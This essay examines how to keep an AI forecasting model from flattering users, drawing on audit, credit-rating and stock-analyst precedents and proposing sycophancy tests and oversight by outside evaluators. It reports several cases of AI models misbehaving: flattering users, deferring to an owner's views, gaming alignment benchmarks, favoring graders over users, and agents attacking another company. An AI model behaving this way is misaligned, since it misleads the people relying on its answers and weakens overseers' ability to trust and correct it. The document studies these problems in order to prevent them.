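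In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy. It no longer promises to stop development on its own whenever safeguards fall behind. It now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it has moved some of the strictest measures into the second group. Anthropic argued that pausing alone while less careful developers continued could make the world less safe. It also added duties, including regular public reports on its models' risks and a published plan for improving its safeguards.

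The argument for the change is serious, and OpenAI made a similar one in 2018 for staying at the cutting edge. But a company can make this argument about almost any expensive promise. A developer of predictors could say that if it refuses to flatter founders, they will go to a competitor that will. Anthropic's board could approve the revision after consulting the trust, and no outsider had to agree. The policy concerns catastrophic risks, so neither version had much to do with whether Claude flatters people.

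Financial pressure on Anthropic has also grown. According to the passage quoted in the forum thread, it agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power until May 2029, with a lower fee at first. That is about $15 billion a year to a company that sells a competing chatbot. Anthropic can pay this only with rapidly growing sales or new investment.

Anthropic reportedly hired lawyers in late 2025 to prepare for a stock market listing. Listing a public benefit corporation makes it easier for shareholders to sue over the balance between profit and mission, because they need a much smaller stake. But it also adds pressure for profit by bringing in investors who bought for the returns and expect good results every quarter. The trust keeps its votes whether or not the company lists, unless a supermajority of shareholders changes its powers.

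### The four cases side by side

| Organization | Main promise | Who could enforce or change it | Pressure | Evidence about answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Ethics Board controls AGI technology | The parties to a secret contract | Its own losses, then competition with ChatGPT | Little on Gemini before and after the reorganizations |
| Meta's FAIR | Open research | Meta's management | Disappointing models, a race for staff | A crowd-pleasing version of Llama 4, from another group |
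| xAI | Truth-seeking AI, public benefit | Mostly Musk | Musk's opinions, need for capital | Several episodes and one analysis of repeated questions |
| Anthropic | Public benefit, trust, no advertising, safety policy | Trustees for board seats, the company for most of the rest | Cost of computing, competitors | Flattery in tests, not linked to any change of structure |

The commitments that changed were mostly ones the owner or management could change alone, and they changed when they slowed the company down. Anthropic's trust is the clearest case of people without shares holding a right that the company can't simply take back. It is still in place, which fits the idea that outside rights make a commitment last. But it is also the youngest of the main arrangements, and DeepMind's contract also looked solid five years after the sale. Anthropic has also grown so fast that its investors have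 had little reason to attack the trust.

These cases aren't a fair sample. Reporters write about labs that lose their independence and rarely about labs that keep it, so successes are easy to miss. A small company that has never trained on user ratings, and never had to defend that decision, would not appear in these stories. Failures can also go unnoticed, as xAI's lost status did for more than a year. We therefore can't tell from these cases what share of such commitments fail.

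There is much less public evidence about how the models' answers changed than about how the companies' structures did. Companies have to register mergers and changes of legal form, but they don't have to publish what a model would have said a year earlier. Only Grok has a public comparison of answers to the same questions over time, and those questions were about politics. The 11 models that Cheng and colleagues found to be flattering included ones from Google, Meta and Anthropic, so some flattery appeared under three quite different company structures. All three companies also trained their models on similar text with similar methods, which may explain more of the flattery than who elects the directors.

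## Has separating truth-tellers from paying clients worked in other fields?

In other fields, reports have become more accurate when clients lost control over the people who write them, provided that someone also rechecked the reports or punished bias. The best evidence comes from pollution audits in India, where researchers changed the relationship between auditors and clients for a randomly chosen group and compared the audit reports with actual pollution levels. Nobody has run a similar experiment with AI companies. The evidence on credit ratings and stock analysts is harder to interpret, but it covers decades instead of two years.

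### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting factories to have a yearly emissions audit, in which a private firm visits three times, measures the pollution and reports to the state regulator. The factories chose and paid these auditors. The regulator thought the reports were useless and barely reviewed them, even though the rules barred an audit firm from serving a factory for more than three years in a row and a firm could lose its license over a false report. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that cost about 40,000 to do properly at a textile plant, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements.

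Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year trial that they ran with the regulator at 473 factories. They put about half of the factories, chosen at random, under a new arrangement with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, so the factory could no longer look for a lenient one or dismiss a strict one.
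- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per factory, whatever they reported.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
- From the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

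The engineers also rechecked some factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit for soot and dust from boilers, while the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, where they would attract little attention. The error in a forecast of 0.25 would be similarly hard to notice if the evidence supported 0.20.

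Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the engineers found it. Under the new system the gap was about 5 points, a drop of roughly 80%. Some firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more violations at the factories where the new rules applied, so better auditors don't explain the difference.

The factories then polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and nearly all of it came from the dirtiest factories, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because honest reports changed what factories did mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened to close factories or cut off their power in fewer than 10% of cases just above the limit, but in more than 70% of cases above ten times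 the limit.

### Why nobody can credit a single change

Every factory in the new system got all the changes at once, and 473 factories were too few to test each change separately. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that the changes would work alone. If factories still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still win business, even with rechecks. If nobody rechecked, a randomly assigned auditor could keep the fee and invent the numbers, or take a bribe. And if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring, honest auditors would lose money.

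The evidence on individual parts of the new system is weaker. When accuracy began to affect auditors' pay, reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations under the new system but didn't rise similarly under the old one. The researchers didn't randomize the timing, so something else could have changed at that moment. Under the old system, auditors also reported more accurately if engineers had recently rechecked one of their other clients. Higher pay alone probably doesn't explain the results, because the average fee rose by 21,000 rupees while honest measurement cost about 26,000 rupees more.

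By a tentative estimate, the new system cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits worth $7,300. But two years is a short time, and the engineers might eventually start colluding with the auditors. There are also few similar reforms to compare it with. In every other audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party hired the auditor directly.

### When borrowers began to pay for credit ratings

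A credit rating is an agency's judgment of how likely a borrower is to repay, so it resembles a predictor's output more closely than a pollution reading does. Agencies used to charge the investors who read the ratings. In the early 1970s, around the time cheap photocopying made ratings easy to share, they began charging the companies whose bonds they rated.

Moody's switched to charging bond issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did so in 1974. In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P switched, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. They estimated the average rise at about a fifth of a rating category, which saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest at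 the time. S&P's ratings rose only where it could expect a larger fee or the issuer had more to gain from a better rating.

The comparison with Moody's rules out most other explanations for the rise, such as a change in the economy, but it doesn't show that S&P became less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* argues that issuers who pay an agency also share more private information with it, and interprets the higher ratings as better informed. This may explain part of the rise. But if S&P's earlier ratings were right on average, extra information should have lowered some ratings and raised others, leaving the average about the same. Likewise, if a founder pays for a forecast and uploads better accounts, the added information should make the forecast worse about as often as it makes it more favorable.

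Charging investors again would not remove the bias. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) finds that ratings paid for by investors can lean toward those clients' positions, though less so when the rated company has sophisticated investors. An agency's owners can also bias its ratings. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) covers the decade after 2000, when two shareholders held about 23.5% of Moody's. It finds that Moody's gave more favorable ratings than S&P to companies in which those two shareholders had important investments. A rule about which customers pay would not prevent this kind of owner influence, which resembles Grok's deference to Elon Musk.

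Separating teams within a credit rating agency may help. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Griffin and Tang of one agency's ratings of complex bundles of debt. The agency's surveillance team judged the bundles more accurately than its ratings team, which was closer to the business side. Where the two teams disagreed, the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades.

### Competition when errors take years to show

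Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, tested whether competition makes rating agencies more accurate by following the growth of a third agency, Fitch, which grew faster in some industries than in others. In the median industry, Fitch's share of bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. As its share increased, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and S&P's ratings became worse at predicting default. In one analysis, companies with poor ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with good ratings when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

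Becker and Milbourn think the most likely reason is that competition reduces the future profits that make a good reputation worth protecting. A flattering rating pleases the issuer immediately, but its error may take years to show. They cite other research in which competition improved the work of stock analysts, whose predictions can be checked sooner and who are paid by different people. The founder's three-year forecast is more like a bond rating than a stock analyst's prediction.

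Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, dispute Becker and Milbourn's finding. After allowing for unobserved differences between industries, they found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. Becker and Milbourn had also tried to account for such differences, for instance by predicting Fitch's growth from its position in 1995. It is therefore uncertain whether competition does harm, but neither result gives much reason to expect that competition between several predictors would make their forecasts of founders' prospects more honest.

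### Stock analysts and investment bankers

Stock research is the closest precedent for a firewall inside a company. In the 1990s the large American investment banks employed both analysts, who advised investors on which shares to buy, and bankers, who earned fees from the companies that had issued those shares. According to *GAO's Securities Research* (2012), a report by the US Congress's audit office, investigators found that bankers at some firms evaluated analysts, influenced their pay, and implicitly promised potential clients favorable research. At the peak, analysts issued 35 "buy" recommendations for every "sell".

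Regulators reached a settlement with ten firms in 2003 and with two more in 2004. The firms paid more than $1.4 billion and had to house research and banking separately. They could no longer base analysts' pay on banking revenue, let bankers decide which companies to cover, or send analysts to win banking clients. Independent monitors checked that they complied. Regulators also wrote industry-wide rules, which were weaker than the settlement in some respects.

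By June 2003 the ratio of buy to sell recommendations had fallen to 3 to 1, but this is poor evidence that the settlement worked. The first firms had agreed to it only that April, and the dot-com crash had already given analysts good reason to be pessimistic. GAO reviewed ten studies of the reforms. Five of the six that measured optimism found that it had declined, but results were mixed on whether recommendations had become more profitable or earnings forecasts more accurate. *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) found that optimistic recommendations became rarer and more informative.

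A comparison between banks is more revealing. *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias* (Larocque, 2017) describes a study by Larocque and two colleagues of whether analysts between 1998 and 2009 were more positive than other analysts about companies that did business with their own bank. Before the settlement, analysts across the industry showed this bias. Afterward it fell by as much as 81% at the 12 punished banks but remained strong at the others, although the industry-wide rules applied to both groups. The remaining bias at the punished banks came from analysts who had worked there before the settlement, while new analysts showed none. By the end of the period, the bias at these banks had disappeared.

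Larocque credits the punishment, which raised the expected penalty for biased advice. But the 12 banks also had to follow stricter rules, and regulators hadn't picked them at random. The study therefore can't separate fear of another penalty from the effect of a stronger barrier. It does suggest the general rules achieved little by themselves. GAO reports that regulators also encouraged firms to follow a voluntary industry code for analysts who cover bonds, with limited success.

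The settlement also had drawbacks. *The Global Settlement, All-Star Analyst Departures, and Their Impact* (2016) finds that many top-ranked analysts left the business when banks could no longer tie their pay to banking revenue. According to *Institutional Investor*'s *After Regulators Cracked Down, Wall Street Banks Cleaned Up Their Research*, a later study found that recommendations improved for large professional investors but not for ordinary ones.

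### How long the analysts' barrier lasted

In 2010 the banks asked to end the restrictions. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) agreed to remove only some of them, as Posner describes. In 2015 the industry's own regulator, FINRA, adopted Rule 2241, which covers many of the same conflicts, and the banks later cited that rule as a reason to end the rest of the settlement. *SEC's Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025) records the commission's consent on 5 December 2025, and a court approved the change in the Morgan Stanley case 11 days later, according to a database at NYU Law. The barrier had lasted 22 years, though in a weaker form after 2010.

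In *Time to Move On*, FINRA's chief executive, Cook, defends the decision to drop the requirement that a chaperone be present for every communication between bankers and analysts. Rule 2241, which applies to more than 250 other firms, still bars bankers from reviewing draft research or influencing analysts' pay. Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, warned that dropping the requirement could corrupt research again. Cook replies that in 2014 analysts at several settlement firms improperly sought banking business anyway.

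Those breaches show that the settlement was imperfect, but it may still have been useful. Larocque's results give some support to Levitt's worry, since bias survived at banks that had only the industry-wide rules. Rule 2241 is broader than those early rules and may work better, but it may also become looser. FINRA plans to "streamline" its research rules, and the banks' trade association, in *SIFMA's Form Meets Function*, wants to replace some specific conflict disclosures with a standard notice.

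### What the effective barriers had in common

| Arrangement | Who pays and chooses | Who checks | Cost of bias | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The factory | Almost nobody | Loss of license, mostly on paper | Compliance overstated by 29 points |
| Gujarat, new system | A central fund pays, chance decides | Engineers repeat 20% of readings | Lower pay | Overstated by about 5 points |
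| S&P after 1974 | The issuer pays | Events, often years later | Damage to reputation | Ratings up by a fifth of a category |
| The 12 punished banks | The bank, without its bankers' input | Monitors and regulators | Large penalties, court-backed terms | Bias down by up to 81% |
| Other banks | The bank, under weaker rules | Regulators | Smaller expected penalties | Bias remained strong |

Having someone other than the client pay helped, but a complete break wasn't always necessary. Analysts at the 12 banks still got their salaries from companies that wanted banking business. In Gujarat, who chose the auditor probably mattered at least as much as who paid, because factories could have kept hiring lenient auditors even if a central fund had covered the fees.

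Only the Gujarat trial quickly checked answers against reality. The settlement's monitors checked whether banks followed the rules, and nobody punished an analyst just because a recommendation turned out badly. That may be why the evidence that separation reduced optimism is stronger than the evidence that it improved accuracy.

Penalties mattered when someone could apply them. Before the trial, Gujarat could already revoke dishonest auditors' licenses, but it had no reliable way to find those auditors. In both Gujarat and the American banks, the pressure to change came from outside the organizations that benefited from bias. LawZero's funding already keeps users' money away from its predictor, but no outsider yet has comparable power to recheck its answers or penalize bias.

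### How far the comparison carries over to a predictor

People who use a predictor can have much the same motive as clients in other fields. A factory owner wants a low pollution reading, a borrower wants a high credit rating, and a founder wants a high probability of success. None of them has to ask for a lie if they can choose a lenient assessor. A company does much the same when it releases the best-liked of ten honestly trained predictors. Random assignment of auditors in Gujarat ended factory owners' ability to choose lenient ones, and selecting releases by their accuracy on a fixed dataset would likewise prevent a company from choosing a predictor for its popularity.

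A second measurement can expose a false pollution reading within days, but exposing a biased predictor takes many resolved cases, about 30 if it reports 0.35 where the true chance is 0.20. However, a tester can easily put thousands of questions to a predictor, which would be impossible with a human auditor.

The comparison fails because better incentives don't directly change a model's behavior. Gujarat's auditors could measure the pollution and decide what to write, so they became more honest as soon as honesty was in their interest. A model has no salary or license to lose. Its bias comes from training and selection, and remains after the company's incentives improve, until someone retrains or replaces the model. The closest human parallel is the analysts who kept their old bias after the settlement. A new predictor is like a newly hired analyst only if its developer doesn't build it from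 the old predictor.

Bonuses and penalties therefore have to reach the people who train and release the model, but even then the Gujarat bonus would be risky to copy. An auditor's report was unlikely to change the pollution before the engineers arrived to recheck it. Publishing a forecast, however, can make it come true, so a bonus for accuracy after release would work against consequence-invariant training. A safer recheck would use questions whose outcomes the forecast can't influence, or forecasts that the testers keep sealed until the outcome is known.

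## What rules would a working firewall need, and who could check them?

A working firewall would need rules on training rewards, release decisions, product data, staff targets, the app around the predictor, and changes to the rules themselves. LawZero's training specification covers rewards and releases, but not staff targets, customers' apps or rule changes. Someone outside the organization also has to be able to detect a breach. Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting outside evaluators in late 2026, but they mainly study whether AI systems could escape human control. Their announced plans don't mention sycophancy or the metrics used to decide releases.

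### Rules for training and release

The training reward should contain no approval data, including thumbs ratings, return visits, purchases, and scores from a model that predicts any of these. This rule would have removed the thumbs reward from OpenAI's April 2025 update. Meta's researchers trained a model to estimate which replies would earn a heart, and without the ban on predicted approval, a developer could keep using such a model after it stopped collecting ratings. The rule doesn't remove flattery from other sources, such as sample answers written by an agreeable chatbot or a grading model whose criteria stress warmth. An auditor can check compliance by listing every term in the reward and tracing the data behind it.

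Before training starts, the developer should also write down how it will choose which version to release. It could commit to releasing the version with the lowest average error on 5,000 questions held by an outsider, and to rejecting any version whose estimates are on average more than a point too high. If several versions score about the same, a random draw can decide. Under this rule, the flattering version of GPT-4o, HH, might still have been released by chance, but not because users returned to it more often.

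OpenAI instead concluded from that episode that it should give testers' impressions more weight, even when the numbers look good. This is compatible with fixed criteria if every version must still meet them and testers' impressions can only count as a further reason to block it.

Fixed criteria don't control what happens before the developer applies them. A team could train 30 versions, quietly drop the 20 that founders liked least, and apply the criteria to the other 10. The developer therefore has to register every version when its training ends, including the ones it discards.

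### Rules for staff, products and amendments

People who train the predictor should have no routine access to ratings, usage figures or A/B results. A log should record every exception, including who got access, what data they saw and why. If someone reads the log, it would expose a manager who quietly shared a dataset between teams, but it can't capture what colleagues tell each other in informal conversation.

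Nobody who trains or releases the predictor should have a target, bonus or promotion that depends on engagement. The people who choose which version to release would then not be working toward a goal like OpenAI's 5% increase in daily users, though staff who own shares would still gain from growth. If the team is judged on calibration instead, an outsider should choose the test questions, because the team could fill the test with easy ones.

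The organization should disclose any software that changes an answer before it reaches the user, whether by filtering it, rewording it or substituting a different question. For example, it would have to disclose that an app hid every estimate below 30%. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a related point about AI agents from Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, that an evaluator who tests only the model may miss the effect of the software around it. But disclosure helps only users who read it, and it doesn't stop an app from surrounding a correct number with praise.

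Management should need an outsider's consent to change any of these rules. Most of the promises that AI companies dropped were ones they could change alone. California's agreement with OpenAI, which ends only if both sides consent, shows that a company will sometimes accept such a term. A predictor's developer could give a similar right to a university, or to trustees with no stake in its income. To fix a badly drafted rule quickly, management could make emergency changes that lapse after 30 days unless the outsider consents. The rules must also apply to every predictor that the organization or its subsidiaries run, because otherwise management could avoid them by building a second predictor.

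### Scoring forecasts against outcomes

A tester can detect general optimism by comparing forecasts with what happens. The tester picks questions that will resolve within weeks, records the predictor's probabilities, and keeps them sealed so that they can't influence events. The usual measure of error is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. A forecast of 0.20 scores 0.04 if the event doesn't happen and 0.64 if it does. The tester should also compare the average forecast with the share of events that happened, because the Brier score doesn't show whether forecasts tend to be too high.

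Questions about the future are also hard to cheat on, because no developer can have trained a model on their answers. Published tests lack this protection, and Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game alignment benchmarks.

This test can miss a predictor that leans toward whatever each user believes, since its errors for optimists and pessimists may cancel out. Leaning toward users can even improve the result. *PARROT* (2025) describes research by Sicilia and colleagues in which mirroring users sometimes improved a model's apparent calibration. That could easily happen if founders have information about their companies that the predictor lacks. To test a forecast like the founder's, one also has to assume that a predictor honest about next month's sales is honest about profits three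 years away.

### Reversing the asker's opinion

Another test doesn't require outcomes. The tester asks the same question twice with the same evidence. In one version the founder writes, "I expect this company to make a profit in its third year", and in the other, "I don't expect this company to make a profit in its third year". The tester subtracts the second estimate from the first and averages the differences over many pairs. If the predictor ignores the asker's wishes, the average should be close to zero, apart from any difference justified by treating the founder's opinion as evidence.

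Suppose the tester uses 1,000 pairs, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.15. The standard error, which measures how far the average is likely to stray by chance, is

0.15 / √1000 = 0.0047

By convention, a result counts as real if chance alone would produce one that large no more than 5% of the time, which requires an average 1.96 standard errors from zero. To pass that threshold in four tests out of five (80% power), the true shift has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

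(1.96 + 0.84) × 0.0047 = 0.013

The test can therefore usually detect a shift of about 1.3 percentage points. In the earlier example of a penalty for disagreement, founders who expected 35% and 5% got estimates ten points apart, which the tester could detect with about 18 pairs. With 1,000 pairs, the tester could detect a penalty a tenth as heavy. Scoring forecasts against yes-or-no outcomes is much noisier, so the tester would need about 7,000 resolved questions with a true chance near 20% to detect an upward bias of 1.3 points.

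The 0.15 figure is an assumption, which a small pilot could replace with a measured value. The pairs should also cover different companies, because 1,000 pairs about the same ten companies would contain much less information.

### Separating flattery from evidence

A founder's opinion can be real evidence, so some shift in the model's estimate may be justified. *BASIL* (2025) separates this from deference to the user by asking a model for a probability three times: with no opinion in the prompt, with a third party's opinion, and with the same opinion as the user's own. Suppose the estimates are 0.20, 0.22 and 0.27. The rise to 0.22 shows how much the model treats the opinion as evidence, and the further rise to 0.27 happens only because the opinion is the user's. BASIL measures these changes in log odds, the logarithm of the odds, and on that scale about 70% of the total shift in this example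 comes from the user's identity. A founder may know more than a stranger, so the third party in the prompt should have the same knowledge and reasons for optimism.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) adds experts and reference works to the comparison. Some of its prompts contrast a university professor's answer with the user's, and others describe a source as 20, 50 or 90% reliable. An honest predictor should give more weight to the more reliable source, whoever is asking.

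Researchers already run tests like these on language models. *SWAY* (2026) comes closest to the reversal test. It changes only the user's stance, not the facts, so any change in the answer must come from the stance. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* adds a remark such as "I think the answer is B" to a multiple-choice question and measures the change in the model's probabilities, so no second model has to grade the replies. The test would be even easier to run on a predictor, which already outputs a probability.

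Other tests measure how often a model agrees with the user. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), two older open models, Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B, matched the user's stated opinion on philosophical questions 59.7% and 84% of the time, respectively. These rates are harder to interpret because the models may have expressed some of the same views to anyone, so a tester needs the reversed version too.

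Small details of wording can also move results by much more than 1.3 points. The researchers showed each philosophical question with its two options in both orders, because Gemma had a 93% bias toward option A. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of one sycophancy benchmark, cites a finding that accuracy moved by up to 76 percentage points when the formatting changed but the meaning did not. It also cites work by Laban and colleagues in which asking only "are you sure?" reversed 46% of answers across ten models and seven tasks. Both halves of a pair should therefore be identical except for the opinion.

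Some changed answers are improvements. *PARROT* describes a benchmark, SycEval, that found overall sycophancy of about 58%, but most of those changes were from a wrong answer to a right one. Passing one test also doesn't guarantee passing another. On a different benchmark, models' scores for taking sides, mirroring the user and accepting delusions were only weakly correlated. *Don't Blame The Preferences* uses separate tests for factual answers, opinions and social flattery, and an auditor of a predictor would probably need a similar range.

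The reversal test can't detect a predictor that is equally optimistic with everyone, or one that favors its owner's views. Testers must therefore also score the predictor's forecasts, including some on subjects the owner cares about. They should send both the reversal questions and the forecasting questions through the ordinary app, in the words founders use, because a developer could otherwise train the predictor to behave well on anything that looks like a test.

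### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from the nonprofit METR had started to receive this access. One of Anthropic's conditions is that evaluators hold no shares in the company they assess. On 16 November, OpenAI named METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire as its evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

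The table gives the main terms of three of these arrangements. The terms come from EconoTimes, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and statements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Evaluator | Access | Publication and redaction | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk staff | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in set categories and decides what falls in them | Risks, incidents and safety practices |
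| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and staff | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | Whether models undermine their developers' control |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and selected internal tests | Transluce controls the text; OpenAI may request redactions and bars results on internal-only models | Whether OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a score) |

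Sycophancy is at best marginal to these subjects. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* covers three areas, which are alignment, control and the speed-up of AI research. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* lists what outsiders examined in GPT-5, including autonomy, scheming, laboratory biology and cyberattacks, but not flattery. Transluce could perhaps treat flattery as a form of manipulation. Apollo Research's earlier work with OpenAI came closer to studying sycophancy. It found that models can increasingly favor graders' preferences over users' instructions as training goes on.

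None of these plans mentions A/B results, return visits or staff targets. The evaluators might still find some breaches, such as thumbs ratings in the training data or rewards they can examine. But they would need the records of the release decision to find out why a company chose one version over another. Apollo Research makes a similar argument about safety in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), saying that testing the final version of a model is not enough because many risks also depend on the procedures around it.

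### What evaluators can publish

Anthropic's redaction categories include customer data, privileged legal material and model architecture, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. The customer-data category could matter most for a firewall, because a company might argue that it covers ratings and usage figures.

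Anthropic redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) to protect information that could help competitors, removing most of the evidence METR had found most informative. For that assessment, Anthropic could redact anything non-public, a broader right than it had described in October. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list important evidence it couldn't discuss. An audit of flattery should lose less to redaction, since competitors would learn almost nothing about how to build a better model from a result like "the average shift was 1.3 points".

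Access to staff is a more serious limit at OpenAI. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo Research's team must bring in OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with employees who contact it without prior approval. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently, though it can report a refusal to confirm. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack. The Model Behavior team had discussed its doubts about HH there, so an assessor on these terms could have missed the best evidence of the problem.

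OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Mowshowitz welcomes the program because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but argues that it falls short of the access Altman promised in September.

### How independent are the evaluators?

METR and Transluce take no payment for this work, so neither depends on a developer's fees as Gujarat's auditors once did. But developers still control much else. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides whether they get more access, although Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Before the arrangement began, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies (which METR discloses), and that Anthropic can revoke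 any authority it grants. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support such evaluators, including their funding and independence. A legal right of access would address part of Gyges's criticism.

Unlike Gujarat's auditors, Transluce will give its full, unredacted findings to a body with the power to act on them, the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. The committee can halt a release, though it probably would not do so over a forecast that is five points too high.

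An evaluator of a predictor also needs a specific claim to check. Cotra observes that AI companies don't make standardized safety claims that an outsider could cleanly verify. On flattery, a developer could claim, for example, that reversing the asker's opinion moves the predictor's estimates by less than two points on average. LawZero could make such a claim as soon as it has a working predictor. Since it lists the heads of METR and Transluce among its outside researchers, a different evaluator might be a better choice for checking LawZero's claim.

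### Would isolation hide real mistakes?

A firewall that keeps out users' ratings may also keep out useful information. OpenAI defended its use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down data by saying that a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong". Suppose the predictor reads a founder's accounts as dollars when they are in thousands of dollars. The founder will spot the error at once, but the training team might not find it for months.

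The firewall should treat complaints as claims to check rather than as rewards. The founder's complaint would go to a separate team, which would compare the accounts with what the predictor received and correct the record if it was wrong. The team would have no target for founder satisfaction, and a founder who merely disliked the estimate of 0.20 would get the same estimate again.

Corrections can be biased even when each one is verified, because founders complain mostly about estimates that are too low. Correcting only those raises the average, as in the earlier example of staff targets. The team should therefore look for the cause of each error, search all the accounts for the same fault, and regularly check a random sample of accounts that nobody complained about.

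This is slower and more expensive than training on ratings. It also can't settle complaints about judgment, such as a founder's insistence that the market will triple, until the outcome is known. Ratings can still help the app's designers learn whether people understand what 0.20 means, as long as the designers can't change the number.

### An honest predictor inside a flattering app

A company that licenses an honest predictor can still use it in a product that flatters users. Bengio and colleagues exclude this case from their safety argument, and no rule about training can prevent it.

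The developer can use the license to make it harder for the app to misrepresent the predictor's answers. The app would have to show the exact question, the original probability and any refusal to answer, and the developer could keep a copy of each answer for users to look up. Scientist AI's design would help because the system can return the intermediate statements behind an estimate along with the number. A founder could then see that few trial users had renewed, even if the app added encouragement about having what it takes. Testers posing as founders could run both tests through the app, and the developer could end the license if the results differed from the predictor's own.

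These measures protect the predictor's number better than the impression it makes on users, since a license can hardly forbid every encouraging sentence. They also depend on the developer being willing to lose a customer. If the developer has published the predictor's weights (the file that contains the trained model), anyone can run the predictor without the developer's servers, and a license becomes very hard to enforce.

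### Losing users to a kinder rival

A founder who gets a forecast of 0.20 from an honest predictor may well leave for a more flattering adviser, which the people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments also preferred. Publishing test results would help founders who want accuracy, but probably wouldn't persuade the rest. A firewall can't solve this problem, and a company that adopts one alone may lose users to its competitors.

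The developer could look for customers who lose money when a forecast is wrong. A bank that lends to start-ups has no reason to want an optimistic estimate, and it could require any predictor it buys to pass both tests. Founders could still use any app they liked, but the bank would base its decision on the more accurate estimate. A government could apply the same rules to everyone who sells forecasts, so that honest suppliers wouldn't be at a disadvantage. That would require a legal definition of a forecast, and a chatbot that only calls a plan "promising" might fall outside it.
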